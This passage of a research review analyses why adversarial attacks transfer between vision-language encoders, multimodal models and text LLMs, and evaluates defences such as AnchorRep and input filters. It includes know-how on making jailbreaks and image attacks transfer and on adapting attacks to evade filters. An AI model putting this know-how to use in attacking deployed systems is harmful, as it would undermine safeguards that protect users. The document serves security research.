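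$$\Delta \ell_v \approx \varepsilon\,\|g_v\|\,\cos(g_s, g_v)$$

The surrogate's gradient norm doesn't affect the result, because the attacker uses only the gradient's direction. If ε is 1, the attack raises the loss by 1.0 for a victim with a gradient norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.1, and by 0.8 for a victim with a norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.4. The increase is 25% larger for the first victim, even though its gradient is much less aligned with the surrogate's. Comparing only these two victims would show less transfer to the more similar one, much as the study of 20 language models did across families.

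Demontis and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits and Android malware, using a simpler and a more complex version of several kinds of classifier. For the digits, surrogates and victims learned from separate sets of 5,900 pictures. Within each kind, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Attacks also transferred better between surrogates and victims whose gradients had a higher cosine similarity. However, gradient sizes weren't comparable between kinds of classifier. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to attack.

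*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* comes closest to testing whether gradient agreement could explain transfer between image-text models. The two tended to rise together, but the paper compared one surrogate with only three victims, so the evidence is weak.

The plain cosine can also be the wrong measure. Attacks that limit the change to each colour value usually use only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the surrogate's gradient over three colour values is (10, 1, 1) and the victim's is (0, 1, 1). The cosine is 0.14, but raising all three values by ε raises the victim's loss by 2ε, as much as a direct attack could. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses a measure closer to what such attacks do. It compares three-valued maps of pixel sensitivity, treating gradients below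 a threshold as zero.

### Features that agree on photographs and nowhere else

Two models can have a CKA of 1 and still respond very differently to small changes in the pixels.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, p and q, and q is zero in every real photograph. Model A's feature is p, and model B's is p + 5q. The features are identical on any set of photographs, so CKA is 1. But A's gradient is (1, 0) and B's is (1, 5), which gives a cosine of 0.2. An attacker who wants to raise the feature gets these results from a change of length 1:

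| Attack computed on | Change in A's feature | Change in B's feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 5.1 |

The attack from A works as well on B as on A, while the attack from B loses nearly all its effect on A. The cosine is the same in both directions, so the difference comes entirely from the norms, which are 1 for A and 5.1 for B.

Model A resembles an encoder trained to resist adversarial images, which has learned to ignore q. This would explain why attacks on the resistant encoder FARE worked on models with ordinary CLIP, but not the other way round, in Mei and colleagues' experiments. Resistant encoders seem to have much smaller gradients. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured a series of ResNet-50 encoders with increasingly strong adversarial training. The feature movement that the gradients predict for a random pixel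 change was about 40 times smaller in the encoder with the strongest training than in the one with the weakest.

Similar features guarantee transfer only if they remain similar under attack. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of image patches that mislead robot-control models, states this condition explicitly. It assumes that a matrix M converts the surrogate's features into the victim's, apart from a residual that changes by at most r under attack. An attack that moves the surrogate's features by a distance d then moves the victim's by at least σd − r, where σ is the smallest factor by which M can stretch a vector.

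In the example, the residual has size 5q. It is zero on every photograph, so the fit looks perfect when measured on clean images alone. But the attack on B changes the residual by 4.9 while moving B's feature by 5.1, so the guarantee for A falls to 0.2.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reached a related condition in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* by studying knowledge transferability, which is how well one model's features serve a new task after training only a new final layer. They argue that models with high knowledge transferability also tend to share attacks, because both depend on how closely a simple (affine) map can turn one model into the other. One of their theorems connects matching outputs to matching gradients, but it requires the difference between the models to be smooth, and the outputs to match on slightly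 shifted inputs as well as on the data. Models A and B fail the second requirement whenever q is not zero.

Their experiments give only modest support. They computed attacks on a ResNet18 and tried them on five networks trained on another dataset. The two ResNets among the five adapted best to the ResNet18's task, with accuracies of 77% and 78%, and the attacks did 54% and 61% as much harm to them as direct attacks did. For the other three networks, this figure was between 32% and 35%, although their accuracies ranged from 28% to 55%. The result may therefore reflect the ResNets' shared architecture more than their transferable knowledge.

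### When gradients are a poor guide

The first-order formula assumes that the victim's gradient stays roughly constant over the whole change. Let the surrogate's loss for a single number x be x, and the victim's be x − sin(2πx)/π. The two losses are equal at every whole number, but there the surrogate's slope is 1 and the victim's is −1. Moving x from 3 to 3.1 raises the surrogate's loss by 0.1 and lowers the victim's by about 0.09, as the opposite slopes suggest. Moving x from 3 to 3.5 raises both losses by 0.5, so the larger attack transfers perfectly even though the gradients at the starting point have opposite signs.

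This can happen because the victim's loss isn't smooth, since its slope rises from −1 to 3 within half a unit. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of classifiers that share few attacks, proves that gradients at right angles don't ensure low transfer unless the models are also smooth. It also gives a lower limit on the probability of transfer, roughly of the form

$$C - k\sqrt{1-S}$$

S is the lowest gradient cosine over all possible inputs, and C and k depend on the individual models. Less smooth models have a lower C and a higher k, which weakens the guarantee. For real networks, S is probably so low that the guarantee is of little use for predicting actual success rates, but it shows why alignment and smoothness have to be considered together.

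Real encoders are far from smooth on the scale of these attacks. Szymkowiak and colleagues changed images in random directions and recorded how large the change was when the features departed from the gradient's prediction by more than 10%. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the median change was 0.05 grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale. An attack with the usual limit may change every colour value by 16 levels, over 300 times as much. The approximation was even worse in the encoder's most sensitive direction, where a change of about one grey level moved the features only about 2% as far as the gradient predicted.

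Gradients can still help an attacker, who recalculates them at every step and needs only a useful direction. Szymkowiak and colleagues also examined ODIN, a method for detecting unusual images that takes one step of 0.36 grey levels. On four classifiers, the score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically only 31% to 64% as far as predicted. The attacks in the image-text study of gradient agreement took steps of two grey levels, so even a single step was far too large for the formula to be accurate.

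The first-order account can still be applied to each step of an attack. The total change in the victim's loss is exactly the sum, over all steps, of the inner product between the step and the victim's average gradient along it. The relevant alignment is therefore that on the partly altered images, and a cosine measured only on the original photographs describes just the start of the attack.

The first-order formula also can't explain why, in Mei and colleagues' experiments, attacks on TeCoA harmed LLaVA with FARE more than attacks on FARE itself did. Under that formula, a direct attack always does the most harm because its cosine is 1. Demontis and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked classifiers by adding corrupted training examples. They suggested that a smoother surrogate can help the attacker avoid poor stopping points in the victim's own loss.

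### Simpler and more robust surrogates

If that is right, some surrogates should work better than others against almost any victim. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler classifiers were better surrogates for making altered test images, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. Their explanation was that a complex classifier's loss changes more than a simple one's when it is retrained on a different sample, so an image fitted to one version is less likely to work against another.

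*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) tested this idea on two CLIP image encoders fine-tuned as classifiers. It varied how strongly the surrogate favoured simple functions while leaving the victim at its normal setting. In both directions, the surrogate with the strongest preference for simplicity transferred best. If feature similarity explained transfer, we would more naturally expect a surrogate at the victim's own setting to transfer best, although the study didn't measure which surrogate had the most similar features. The paper attributes one exception to the surrogate being more robust.

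That explanation conflicts with evidence that attacks made on robust surrogates transfer better. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained classifiers produced attacks that worked on many architectures. Attacks from ordinary surrogates could match these mainly when the victim was a closely related model, such as a larger DenseNet or EfficientNet, and the paper attributes these exceptions to similar features. Feature similarity may therefore matter most between closely related models, while the surrogate's robustness may matter more between unrelated ones.

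The most careful test on image-text encoders is by Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*. They attacked six encoders one at a time, moving images towards the text for a chosen class. They then gave the images to a ResNet-50 that had learned from labelled photographs without text. Their evidence score measures how much the attack raised the ResNet's preference for the target class, compared with other randomly chosen classes. For scale, an even blend of the original with a real photograph of the target scored about 5.4. These are the results for 300 images per encoder at a pixel limit of 16/255:

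| Surrogate | Training against attacks | Similarity to target text in surrogate | Evidence score | Target in ResNet's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 0.48 | 0.5 | 2% |
| SigLIP | no | 0.28 | 0.3 | 1% |
| FARE | yes | 0.35 | 2.3 | 8% |
| TeCoA | yes | 0.28 | 3.0 | 14% |
| PMG | yes | 0.28 | 3.1 | 13% |
| TRADES | yes | 0.29 | 2.9 | 13% |

All four resistant encoders were much better surrogates than the two ordinary ones. The victim was the same throughout, so its sensitivity can't explain the difference. Attacks made on the resistant encoders might transfer better because those encoders are smoother, because they rely more on features that survive small pixel changes, or because their features are more like the ResNet's. Yang and Zhou tested none of these mechanisms, and they used released encoders that differ in more than their resistance to attacks. Even the best surrogate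 scored well below a blended photograph.

### Fragile patterns learned from shared data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute transfer to the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the right label, and that classifiers learn any pattern that helps. A feature with value f(x) is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive, where y is the label, +1 or −1. It is non-robust if that average becomes negative after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Two models trained on similar data would learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses these features in one model would also work on the other.

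To test whether adversarial changes contain such patterns, the team slightly altered training pictures so that a classifier gave them a chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog. They then trained new classifiers on the altered pictures with those wrong labels and tested them on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 63% when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95% after normal training. It was still 44% when each class was always given the same wrong label, which made the visible content consistently misleading. Since the new classifiers could still recognise many ordinary pictures, the changes must have contained information about the real classes.

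The evidence about transfer is thinner. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the second kind of mislabelled pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones the ResNet-50's attacks fooled most often. But five architectures are too few to rule out much, and some may be better at learning from any dataset.

This explanation is a narrower version of feature similarity, in which only the fragile features have to match. CKA could easily miss them, since features that vary little between ordinary photographs barely affect its score.

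It also doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that don't transfer and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should learn good representations from them alone.

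Results on image-text encoders suggest that these patterns may not be shared very widely. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that ALIGN, another image-text model, can still recognise adversarial images computed on CLIP. In Yang and Zhou's test, nothing prevented ordinary CLIP and SigLIP from relying on fragile patterns, but attacks computed on them barely transferred to the ResNet. The theory allows for this if the ResNet learned different patterns from different data. But then it can't explain why attacks computed on the resistant encoders did transfer, unless those attacks used more robust features that the ResNet shared.

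### Overfitting to the surrogate

Yang and Zhou observed overfitting when they replaced their 20-step attack with a stronger 100-step one. On ordinary CLIP at 16/255, similarity to the target text rose from 0.48 to 0.57, while the evidence score fell from 0.66 to 0.31. The evidence score fell in five of their six comparisons, all except TeCoA at 16/255. The stronger attack also used a different update rule, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

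Overfitting explains how transfer can improve while both models stay the same. Zhao and colleagues treat the gradient from each random crop as a shared part plus a part specific to that crop. When M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops, the shared part remains and the crop-specific parts largely cancel. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine between gradients from consecutive steps rose from near zero in M-Attack to about 0.2 in M-Attack-V2.

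A simple calculation shows how much averaging could help. Suppose each gradient contains a shared part of length 1, a quirk of the surrogate of length 1, and crop noise of length 3, all at right angles. Suppose also that the noise is independent between crops, the quirks are independent between surrogates, and the victim responds only to the shared part:

| Gradients averaged | Length of remaining quirk | Length of remaining noise | Cosine with victim's gradient |
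|---|---|---|---|
| 1 crop, 1 surrogate | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 crops, 1 surrogate | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 1 crop on each of 3 surrogates | 0.58 | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| 10 crops on each of 3 surrogates | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The cosine more than doubles without any change in how similar the models are. Adding crops can't remove the surrogate's quirk, which is present in every crop, so the cosine can't exceed 0.71 with one surrogate. Adding surrogates reduces the quirk only if they don't share it. Three CLIP encoders probably share some quirks, which would explain why surrogates with different training help more. IAU-FOA's changes to brightness and tint may help in the same way as crops.

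These gains still seem to depend on the pair of models. The study that introduced DeBias-Attack also compared two older attacks that change both the picture and the caption. Co-Attack uses a single version of the picture, while SGA uses several rescaled copies and several captions. The success rates are for finding the right caption:

| Surrogate and victim | Co-Attack | SGA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
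| ALBEF to TCL | 40% | 87% | 48 |
| TCL to ALBEF | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| CLIP transformer to convolutional CLIP | 30% | 54% | 24 |
| CLIP transformer to ALBEF | 9% | 23% | 14 |
| ALBEF to CLIP transformer | 30% | 37% | 7 |

The gains are largest between related models. (An attack that changed only the caption already reached 30% from ALBEF to the CLIP transformer, so Co-Attack's altered pictures probably contributed little there.) Augmentation may remove noise that hides what two models have in common, in which case similarity would still limit transfer. This reading is tentative because the two attacks differ in more than the rescaled copies.

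### Observations that would separate the explanations

With open models, researchers can test feature similarity against each rival directly:

| Experiment | If feature similarity decides transfer | If the rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange surrogate and victim | About equal transfer in both directions | Victim sensitivity: more transfer to the model with larger gradients |
| Compare pairs with equal CKA but different gradient cosines during the attack | No difference | Gradient alignment: more transfer with a higher cosine |
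| Make a surrogate smoother while its CKA with the victim stays the same | No change | Smoothness: more transfer |
| Vary training data and architecture separately, among pairs with equal CKA | No difference | Fragile patterns: more transfer when the training data are shared |
| Compare pairs with equal CKA but different success at learning each other's tasks | No difference | Knowledge transferability: more transfer when the knowledge carries over |
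| Add crops, with both models fixed | No change | Overfitting: more transfer |

The CLIP and FARE results in the first experiment, and the M-Attack-V2 results in the last, go against what feature similarity would predict. Similarity therefore can't be the only cause of transfer, but it could still account for much of the remaining variation.

To measure that remainder, a study should first remove the effect of victim sensitivity. Liang and colleagues' measure of adversarial transfer roughly does this by dividing the harm from a transferred attack by the harm from a direct attack on the same victim. In the first-order formula, the victim's norm cancels, leaving only the cosine. A study could calculate this ratio for many pairs of encoders, then check whether CKA still helps predict it once the gradient cosine along the attack is known. If it doesn't, CKA was at best a rough substitute for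 gradient alignment.

The mislabelling experiment could also be repeated with image-text encoders. Researchers would divide adversarial images made on CLIP into those that fool other encoders and those that don't, then train a new encoder on each group with the target captions. If fragile but real patterns explain transfer, the encoder trained on the images that transfer should describe ordinary photographs much better. Equal results would suggest that transfer doesn't depend on the information an image contains about the target.

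## Does making a model's features less like other models' features protect it?

A correlation between feature similarity and transfer can also reflect other differences between models, such as how easy each one is to fool. A researcher can avoid much of this problem by making one model's features less similar to those of other models and attacking it before and after the change. The architecture and original training stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in the attacks' success rate.

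Making a model's features less similar to other models' features shows whether similarity matters only if the intervention changes little else. If the same training also makes the model harder to jailbreak in general, fewer attacks will succeed whether or not similarity matters. If lower similarity is what protects the model, the protection should disappear when the researcher leaves out the part of the training that lowers it. Attacks computed directly on the changed model should also work about as well as before, because they don't depend on what it has in common with other models.

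### How AnchorRep works

AnchorRep, the defence that Wertheizer and colleagues built on their correlations, is an intervention of this kind on text-only language models. It trains a small set of additional weights on 30 harmful requests, 500 ordinary texts and 200 harmless requests that sound harmful. It uses no attack strings. The training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

$$L = \gamma\,\mathrm{CKA} + \alpha L_{\text{direction}} + \delta L_{\text{refusal}} + \beta L_{\text{features}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{output}}$$

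The CKA term pushes the model's middle-layer features away from those of a fixed reference model, called the anchor. The direction loss moves the model's features for harmful requests towards the features it has when it refuses. The refusal loss trains the model to write refusals, and Wertheizer and colleagues leave it out for models that already refuse reliably. The last two losses keep the model's features and outputs on harmless text close to the original. So up to two of the five losses teach refusal directly.

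The CKA term is also weaker than it looks, because each training step compares only two to four prompts. With two prompts, subtracting the average leaves two opposite vectors, v and −v. Every model then has the same table of inner products apart from scale. CKA, which ignores scale, is therefore always 1, and the term can't change the features. Mistral's training included ordinary texts in the CKA term, so more of its steps should have had at least three prompts.

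### Less transfer, but also weaker direct attacks

Wertheizer and colleagues tested five models with about 2,000 GCG strings from 20 source models, and checked the answers by hand. They also ran GCG directly on each model, before and after the defence:

| Model | Transferred attacks, before | Transferred, after | Direct attacks, before | Direct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.0% | 1.1% | 76% | 40% |
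| Vicuna-7B | 2.9% | 0.0% | 86% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% | 0.4% | 2% | 2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.3% | 0.0% | 54% | 42% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1% | 1.0% | 42% | 10% |

(The paper's tables disagree slightly about the smallest rates, but none of the defended rates exceeds about 1.1%.)

The effect on Mistral is large and clearly real. Transfer to the other four models was low to begin with, so they provide much less evidence. On a second set of harmful requests, transfer to Mistral fell from 11.8% to 2.0%, while transfer to Qwen rose slightly, from 5.4% to 6.4%.

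The results for direct attacks are a problem for the similarity explanation. The team tested GCG and four other attacks. One changes the vectors that represent the words, PAIR and TAP use another language model to keep rewriting the request, and AutoDAN searches for readable jailbreak prompts. The defence weakened direct attacks in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model, and reduced the average success rate from 54% to 36%. This suggests that the training made the models harder to jailbreak in general.

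General hardening could also explain why transferred attacks lost more effectiveness than direct ones. A transferred string is usually a weaker attack, so a moderate increase in resistance may stop it. An attacker working directly on the defended model can keep adjusting the string until it works.

Several direct attacks still often succeed. Changing the word vectors works on 88% of requests to Vicuna and 86% to Qwen. PAIR succeeds on 66% of requests to Mistral, AutoDAN on 64% to Phi-3, and TAP on 58% to Mistral, exactly as before the defence.

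### The defence works without the similarity loss

The ablations on Mistral, with Qwen-1.5-7B as the anchor, test the similarity explanation more directly. The last column gives the change in how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful:

| Training | CKA with anchor on harmful requests | Transferred attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses, chosen weights | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4 points |
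| No similarity loss | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32 points |
| Similarity loss doubled | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49 points |
| No refusal-direction loss | 0.61 | 0.0% | +30 points |
| No loss on refusal texts | 0.67 | 6.0% | +5 points |

Removing the similarity loss doubles CKA with the anchor, yet no transferred attack succeeds. Removing the loss on refusal texts lets some attacks succeed, even with the similarity loss still active. In these runs, the similarity loss seems to matter mainly for limiting unnecessary refusals, although Wertheizer and colleagues call it the core security mechanism. Its effect on refusals is also erratic, since setting its weight to a quarter of the chosen value raises them by 76 points.

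The other losses might also lower similarity. The ablation doesn't include undefended Mistral's CKA with Qwen, so 0.58 could already be a large drop. But then the drop would be a side effect of learning to refuse, and the experiment couldn't show whether the lower similarity or the refusals stopped the attacks.

Attacks on Mistral make the similarity explanation even less likely. Before the defence, Mistral's features had little in common with Qwen's (an RSA score of 0.12) and closely resembled those of Zephyr, another Mistral-family model (0.96). Yet strings from Qwen succeeded 47% of the time and strings from Zephyr 45%. After training, the rates were 1% and 0%. The defence therefore blocked attacks both from a model that was already dissimilar and from a close relative that Mistral was never explicitly trained to differ from.

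The anchor can be an undefended copy of the same model. In an early test on Vicuna, pushing the model's features away from those of such a copy reduced the success of attacks from the other sources by 8 points, compared with 2 points when Qwen was the anchor. Changing a model's original features may matter more than making them less like another model's.

On Llama-3, applying the similarity loss in the wrong place made attacks transfer more often. When the team applied it one layer earlier, attacks from the anchor succeeded 22% of the time and those from most other sources 13%, compared with 2% and 1% on the undefended model. When they trained additional weights only in the nine middle layers, the rates rose to 38% and 44%. Giving a similar group of layers more trainable weights reduced transfer to 0.3%. The team didn't provide similarity scores for these runs, but the results show that training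 against similarity doesn't reliably protect a model.

On Mistral, three existing methods that alter features without using an anchor cut transferred attacks to between 1% and 2%, about the same as AnchorRep. But they made the model produce gibberish on 10% to 34% of harmless requests, while AnchorRep caused none.

Increased refusal can't fully explain AnchorRep's success either. Two versions of Llama-3, each trained against two anchors at once, refused fewer than 1% of the harmless requests, compared with 66% for the undefended model, yet transferred attacks against them succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. Defended models often appear to comply but write something useless, such as a guide to sewing a dress in answer to a request about a bomb. The defense may therefore work partly by making models lose the ability to give useful harmful answers.

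The cleanest test would use the similarity loss alone. Wertheizer and colleagues write that this reduces successful attacks to nearly zero, but that the strength needed to do so also disrupts harmless answers. They don't report figures for such a run, and the run they cite as an example actually leaves out the similarity loss. A low attack success rate would mean little anyway if the model could no longer write coherent text. The closest evidence is the run with the similarity loss doubled, where the score on a general test of answer quality fell 2.3 points from 6.4 out of 10.

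### Different encoders in multimodal models

The closest equivalent to AnchorRep for multimodal models would push a vision encoder's features away from CLIP's while keeping the MLLM's descriptions accurate. The most similar experiments instead replace the encoder or train it to resist attacks.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* found that attacks transferred poorly between encoder families inside LLaVA. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) had reported the same pattern for captioning and visual question answering. The two papers describe the experiment in nearly the same words and appear to be versions of one study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

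This result suggests that an MLLM with an unusual encoder would resist attacks computed on common ones, at least until attackers added that encoder to their surrogates. But replacing an encoder also changes its architecture, training data and sensitivity to small pixel changes, any of which might block an attack.

Mei and colleagues' experiments with FARE, an attack-resistant version of CLIP, make it doubtful that protection requires dissimilar features. FARE's developers trained it to give an attacked image roughly the features that ordinary CLIP gives the clean one, so its features on clean photographs should stay close to CLIP's. Yet attacks on CLIP lowered the caption score of LLaVA with FARE by only 2%. FARE differs from CLIP mainly in how it responds to adversarial pixels.

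This protection has limits. Attacks computed on resistant encoders still seriously damaged the performance of LLaVA with FARE. *X-Transfer Attacks*, a study of perturbations that fool many CLIP models, found that adversarially fine-tuned encoders were more vulnerable to visible patches and to changes limited in total size than to changes limited per colour value.

Resistant encoders can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of whether an MLLM reports objects that aren't in the picture, LLaVA scored 86.4 with ordinary CLIP and 74.3 with Sim-CLIP, a resistant version. Combining CLIP with one of two resistant AdvXL encoders kept the score at 86.3 or 86.7. But the combination still contains CLIP, so attackers can still target an encoder they know. Good results on clean pictures also don't show that the combination resists transferred attacks.

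Retraining the projector might block some jailbreak images, as it seems to have done between Prismatic models. It is less promising against feature matching, which relies on features that any useful projector has to pass on to the language model.

None of these studies made an encoder's features less similar to CLIP's while holding its sensitivity and normal performance fixed, so the explanation has not been tested directly in multimodal models.

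### Low similarity without any protection

Even a successful reduction in CKA wouldn't have to protect an MLLM. Suppose an encoder outputs 768 numbers that vary independently and by equal amounts across ordinary photographs. A defender multiplies one of them by 100 and changes the projector to divide it by 100 again. CKA between the old encoder and the new one is then

$$\frac{767+100^2}{\sqrt{768}\,\sqrt{767+100^4}} \approx 0.04$$

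The two encoders now look almost unrelated, but the language model still receives exactly the same input as before for each image, including adversarial ones, so an attack on the original MLLM would transfer perfectly. A useful defence has to change how the whole system responds to adversarial pixels, and the similarity score can fall without that change.

### Filtering the image instead

Input defences leave the model as it is and alter the picture before the encoder processes it. Jia and colleagues tested six of them against their attack IAU-FOA and two older attacks. The rates are averages over six commercial MLLMs, with 100 image pairs per model:

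| Input defence | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing (total variation) | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend (learned purifier) | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO (learned purifier) | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |
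| Average of the six | 42.8% | 49.5% | 68.8% |

Reducing the colour levels has a weak effect because the attack can usually push a value to the next level. The defence leaves 16 levels per colour, about 17 units apart on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attack can change a value by 16 units.

The median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. It lowered IAU-FOA's success by 25 points and MPCAttack's by 31, almost as much as the far more complex DISCO did. Much of each attack therefore seems to depend on differences between neighbouring pixels. This fits Yuan and colleagues' idea that broad changes transfer more reliably than fine ones, although the filter may also remove useful fine patterns.

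So a defender can reduce transfer without changing the model's features for a given input. But IAU-FOA still succeeded more than half the time against the best filter, and the comparison doesn't measure how much each filter worsens descriptions of ordinary pictures. The attacks also weren't designed to get past these filters. An attacker who expected a median filter could apply one in every optimisation step, much as IAU-FOA already applies brightness changes.

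AnchorRep's drop from 36% to 1% isn't comparable to these results, although it looks far better than any of them. The AnchorRep test used text strings meant to jailbreak language models, while the filter tests used strong image attacks on descriptions.

### Shared weaknesses among CLIP models

A defender might try to make a model less like others, but the industry may be making models more alike, because many MLLMs reuse a few vision encoders. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single pattern of pixel changes that would disrupt many CLIP encoders on almost any image. The pattern could change each colour value by up to 12/255.

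At each step, the method selects a few surrogates from a large pool, favouring those that the pattern currently fools least. Huang and colleagues then tested it on nine CLIP encoders that weren't in the pool. Success here is the share of the encoder's normal accuracy that the pattern destroys, averaged over eight sets of images:

| Surrogates in the pool | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
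| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

The size and variety of the surrogate pool matter more than the selection rule. Choosing at random from 16 surrogates at each step still gave 66.9%.

The nine victims include convolutional networks and vision transformers from several developers, so the weakness isn't specific to one set of weights. But some victims were closely related to surrogates. The pool of 64 included a slightly different version of one victim, EVA02-E/14, trained on the same dataset. The pool of 16 achieved most of the gain without that version.

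Huang and colleagues noticed that the adversarial patterns resemble buildings and pieces of text, though CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things such as cheese. Encoders trained on satellite pictures produced patterns that look like satellite pictures. This supports the idea that models learn shared weaknesses from their training data, but it doesn't show that models with more similar features share more of them, because the experiments don't relate attack success to a similarity score.

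The same patterns also affected four MLLMs that use only two encoders between them. The figures show how much of the normal score the pattern destroyed:

| MLLM | Vision encoder | Captions, 1 surrogate | Captions, 64 surrogates | Visual questions, 64 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 34% | 53% | 28% |
| LLaVA-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 9% | 30% | 32% |
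| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 12% | 29% | 18% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 19% | 64% | 54% |

One attack can work on several models that reuse the same encoder, but it doesn't harm them all equally. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA lost about the same share of their score on visual questions, but OpenFlamingo lost far more on captions. BLIP-2 lost much more than MiniGPT-4 on both tasks. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 take images of different sizes, so the researchers had to stretch the adversarial pattern by different amounts, which may explain part of the difference. The rest of each model presumably matters too.

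### Does convergence make attacks transfer more?

Models could also become more alike without sharing any components. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, after comparing 78 vision models and finding that those that solved more tasks had more similar features. As language models improved, they also became more similar to vision models, but the similarity between the two was still low, at about 0.16 on a nearest-neighbour scale that goes up to 1.

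Gideoni and colleagues' evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis concerns vision and language features. Two vision encoders could still converge with each other, which matters more for image attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Vu and others as evidence that overlapping training data increases both feature similarity and attack transfer. If so, models may share more attacks because they learn from the same web data, whether or not greater size has a separate effect.

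In Jia and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-VL, an open MLLM, the larger version was not consistently easier to fool than the smaller one. It should have been if convergence with size made attacks transfer more. With the same 1,000 image pairs, IAU-FOA succeeded on 82.1% for the version with 7 billion parameters and 82.3% for the version with 72 billion. For the four other leading attacks, success rates on the two versions differed by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points, not always in the same direction. Most of the additional parameters are in the language model, so these results are weak evidence about larger vision encoders.

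Huang and colleagues report that larger encoders with more training data tended to be harder to fool. Commercial models don't show a common trend from older to newer versions. Although the later tests used two additional surrogates for both families, M-Attack's success fell from 60% on GPT-4o to 22% on GPT-5.4 but rose from 9% on Claude 3.7 to 54% on Claude Opus 4.8.

None of these results rules out an effect of convergence, because greater robustness in larger models could hide it. Huang and colleagues' 64 surrogates and nine victims are all openly available, so researchers could separate the two effects. They could measure CKA for every pair, compute an attack on each surrogate alone, and divide its effect on each victim by the effect of attacking that victim directly. If convergence matters, this ratio should rise with the size of the two encoders, and the increase should mostly disappear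 among pairs with equal CKA.
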